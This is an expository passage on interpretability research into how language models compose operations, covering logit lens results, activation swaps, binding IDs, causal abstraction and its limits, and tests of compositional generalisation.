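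A low logit lens score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the lens detects information only if the model stores it in the same form as its output vocabulary. Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked only for the first token of each result, so their test for Scorsese was essentially a test for "Martin". A model could represent the director in its middle layers without making "Martin" a likely next word. They found broadly similar patterns with a second decoder, which inserts the vector into another prompt and has the model put it into words.

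A high score also does not mean that the model will answer correctly. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate result was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), and the result was often clearly present in examples that the model got wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models likewise retrieved the intermediate entity but later layers often failed to use it.

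A model's final answer can also become detectable before the intermediate results. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions with up to four steps that models had answered correctly. In GPT-J, an older open model, the final answer to three-step questions was first detectable at the last token at about layer 5 on average, while the two intermediate entities were first detectable there at about layers 10 and 11. A model that worked strictly step by step would show the opposite order. The model may guess the answer early by association and retrieve the intermediate entities afterwards.

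### Additive tasks and direct answers

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the route was related to the geometry of the task. For each task, they looked for a single vector c such that

output vector of the answer ≈ input vector of x + c.

In geometry, adding a fixed vector c is called a translation. The researchers fitted c on 100 examples and tested it on the rest using cosine similarity. The better a translation fitted a task, the weaker the signs of an intermediate result were (r² = 0.65). In four other models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

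Additive tasks might not need an intermediate result. If f adds the vector c₁ and g adds c₂, then g(f(x)) = x + (c₁ + c₂), so a model can store c₁ + c₂ as one vector and never compute x + c₁. If we treat x and the task as two inputs, their effects on the output vector add up, so their interaction is zero. These tasks showed the least compositional processing, although they should have shown the most if additivity were a sign of composition.

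But the correlation is based on only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the other six. Three of the 12 involve translating antonyms. With the second decoder, r² fell to 0.30. The similarity of the answers may also matter. Birth years probably have similar output vectors, so one value of c can come close to all of them, whereas Spanish antonyms are spread across the vocabulary. Consistent with this, how well a translation fitted the second step alone, which has the same kind of answers, also predicted the route (r² = 0.51), while how well it fitted the first step did not (r² = 0.02).

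### Swapping in a result from another run

To show that a model uses an intermediate result, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate result and a place in the model that might hold it.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, where the result has a different value, and save the vector at that place.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but put the saved vector in place of its own.
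4. Check whether the answer changes in the way that the new value predicts.

Suppose the original prompt asks for the antonym of "bogus" in Spanish, and the second asks for the antonym of "philosophical" in German. The answer after the swap depends on what the vector contains and how the model uses it.

| What the model takes from the vector | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "auténtico" |
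| The English antonym, "practical" | "práctico" |
| The finished answer, or the antonym together with the language | "praktisch" |

"Práctico" is the most informative result because neither prompt would produce it alone. The model must have taken "practical" from one run and translated it into Spanish in the other.

Khandelwal and Pavlick ran this test on many pairs of prompts. In the antonym tasks, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, while scores rose by 0.20 for answers like "práctico" and by 0.24 for answers like "praktisch". The model therefore makes some use of the antonym, but the vector also carried other information, and the swap often removed the original answer without producing the predicted one. They made every swap at the same layer and relative position, which won't have been the best place for every prompt. The effects were smaller for products and their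 makers. In the arithmetic tasks, the swap mainly transferred the finished answer, which doesn't show that the model used an intermediate sum.

### Binding names to countries

Experiments on binding more directly address how a model combines two words. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to record that Bob goes with Thailand, not France.

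They proposed that the model gives each pair a label, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both words:

| First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|
| Alice + p₁ | Bob + p₂ |
| France + q₁ | Thailand + q₂ |

p₁ and q₁ label the first pair, and p₂ and q₂ label the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose label matches Bob's.

In their first test, they replaced the vectors at "France" with those of the first country in another text. The model then associated Alice with the new country and still associated Bob with Thailand. The replacement vectors came from a sentence about someone else, so the vectors at a country seem to record the country and a label that works for any name, rather than the name of the person who lives there.

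Feng and Steinhardt next tested whether the labels are added. They estimated q₂ − q₁ by averaging over 500 samples, then added this difference to the vectors at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", which should exchange the countries' labels. They exchanged the names' labels in the same way. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B's answers still matched the original text.

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
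|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Either exchange alone made the model pair each person with the wrong country, but making both restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

These four runs are the kind used to measure interaction. For the first person, the interaction between the two exchanges is 0.97 − 0.00 − 0.00 + 0.99 = 1.96, out of a maximum of 2. Each exchange also reverses the effect of the other, so no increasing transformation of the output could remove the interaction. Yet in the vectors, each word and its label are simply added together. The interaction arises when the model reads out the answer, because the answer depends on whether two labels match. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention could make this comparison by multiplying queries and keys,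 but they did not trace the heads involved.

Adding labels works because each word has its own position in the text, which avoids the ambiguity that arises when a single sum stores several pairs.

The labels also seem to be reusable. When Feng and Steinhardt took labels from a task about coloured shapes and used them for three pairs of names and countries, the model was 71% accurate, compared with 88% for labels from the names-and-countries task itself and 31% for random vectors. This is some of the best evidence that a language model applies one operation to many parts. But they also found a question-answering task where the model used another method.

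Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that longer lists need more than one method. For example, the first prompt might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with the question of what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first.

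| What the copied vector tells the model to find | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| The pair containing Ann | ale |
| The word "pie" itself | pie |
| Nothing new | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer for groups near the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the model relied more on the other two methods. The answer "pie" could also mean that the vector already contained the finished answer, so the researchers ran a separate test to check that the third method was real. They found the same mixture of methods in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula combining all three methods had 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities.

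### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often don't know which part of a vector holds an intermediate result, so they train a program to find it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the theory behind this approach. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm corresponds to a change in the network that has the same effect on the output.

In one common test, a network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to in just one. The natural algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and checks whether the two results agree. To look for the first comparison in the network, distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the network's vectors, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the vectors back. The network matches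 the algorithm well if its answers after these swaps are the ones the algorithm would give if the result of its first comparison were swapped in the same way.

The search can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carried digit in four-digit addition. Swapping the part it found produced the predicted answer on only one of 64 new problems in one version of the model and on eight in another. Either the models did not keep the carried digit in one place, or the method could not find it.

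A more serious problem is that the search can succeed too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the method can use any reversible function instead of a rotation, almost any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. Their main assumptions are that each input gives the network a different internal state and that, for every possible output, each layer has a state that produces it. A flexible enough function can identify the input from the internal state, compute the algorithm's intermediate result itself, and then select a new state that produces the required answer. A perfect match therefore doesn't show that the network computes the intermediate result.

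They found the same problem in practice when they tested language models on naming the person who receives something, as in the example of Mary and John. With a flexible function, they got a perfect match to a simple algorithm even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With a linear function, the match improved roughly in line with the model's performance.

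*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of how this makes direct and compositional processing harder to distinguish. In the example, a system compares the first pair of objects but computes the final answer directly from all four, without comparing the second pair separately. We can still work out the second comparison from the first one and the final answer. If the first pair is the same and the answer is "no", the second pair must be different. With a suitable function, we could therefore describe the system as making both comparisons.

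Geiger and colleagues accept the proof, and even accept that such a system implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can learn from the match how to control it. But they argue that an algorithm explains a system's behaviour only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child who really compares each pair should also succeed with arrows after learning the task with shapes and faces. The researchers see some reason to prefer linear functions, since other parts of a network can easily read information in that form, but they expect the right restriction to vary between systems.

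Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply, because the match was poor when the test names did not appear in the data used to fit the function. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a crucial role, but they see no principled way to decide how complex a function to allow. Even the linear functions sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that linear functions can also learn part of the task.

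Andreas found a similar problem with operations for combining vectors, where a lookup table always gives a perfect fit. The problem is less serious for the binding experiments because Feng and Steinhardt added an average difference between vectors instead of training a function to produce the right answers. They also showed that random vectors did not work, and they reused the labels in other tasks.

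### New combinations

Evans proposed testing whether speakers could use a new name in other sentences. Whether language models pass tests of this kind depends heavily on their training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes earlier findings that larger models and more data can lead to success on new combinations if the training covers enough of the possibilities, but it also cites work showing that coverage alone is not always enough. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies tasks made of several operations in sequence. It requires that each operation appear at each position during training and that the combinations be varied. Fine-tuning on examples of equivalent compositions made Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B significantly better at predicting the output of computer programs.

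The need to see an operation in every position suggests that reuse in transformers can be limited. Each layer has its own weights, so a transformer that carries out the first operation in early layers and the second in later ones may have to learn the same operation twice. This could also help explain why models failed to combine two invented facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe backpatching, a method by Biran and colleagues meant to correct such failures. It copies a vector from a later layer to an earlier one, which gives the model another chance to take the second step. If this works, the model had the necessary knowledge but reached the first result too late to use it. So failure on a new combination doesn't show that a model lacks the parts or the operation.

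Success on tests of generalisation is also hard to interpret. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, point out that a large model may have seen the supposedly new combinations during training. Such tests also measure only whether the answers are right. Xu and colleagues instead showed models all 16 examples of a simple code, which turned four letters into a grid of 16 cells, with each letter controlling four cells. They asked for a program that reproduces the code and scored it from 0 to 100 on how compactly and correctly it described the code.

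| Cells controlled by each letter | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row | 95.7 | 92.9 | 0 |
| A square block | 57.1 | 43.0 | 0 |
| A column | 27.3 | 30.4 | 0 |
| Four random cells | 0.7 | 10.0 | 0 |

The rule is equally simple in all four versions, since each letter always determines the same four cells, but o3-mini scored almost zero on the random version. Its programs made hardly any mistakes, but they were nearly as long as a table listing all 16 examples, so the model had mostly copied the examples instead of finding the rule. It would have scored almost full marks on a test that checked only the programs' outputs. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The programs a model writes also may not reflect how it would process the letters itself.

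Researchers would learn more about processing from tests of generalisation if they also swapped intermediate results. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional route to generalise better than the direct one, but they did not test this. Researchers could teach a model several first and second steps while holding back some combinations. If the model applies the same second step to any first result, swapping in a new first result should produce the correct answer even for a combination absent from training.
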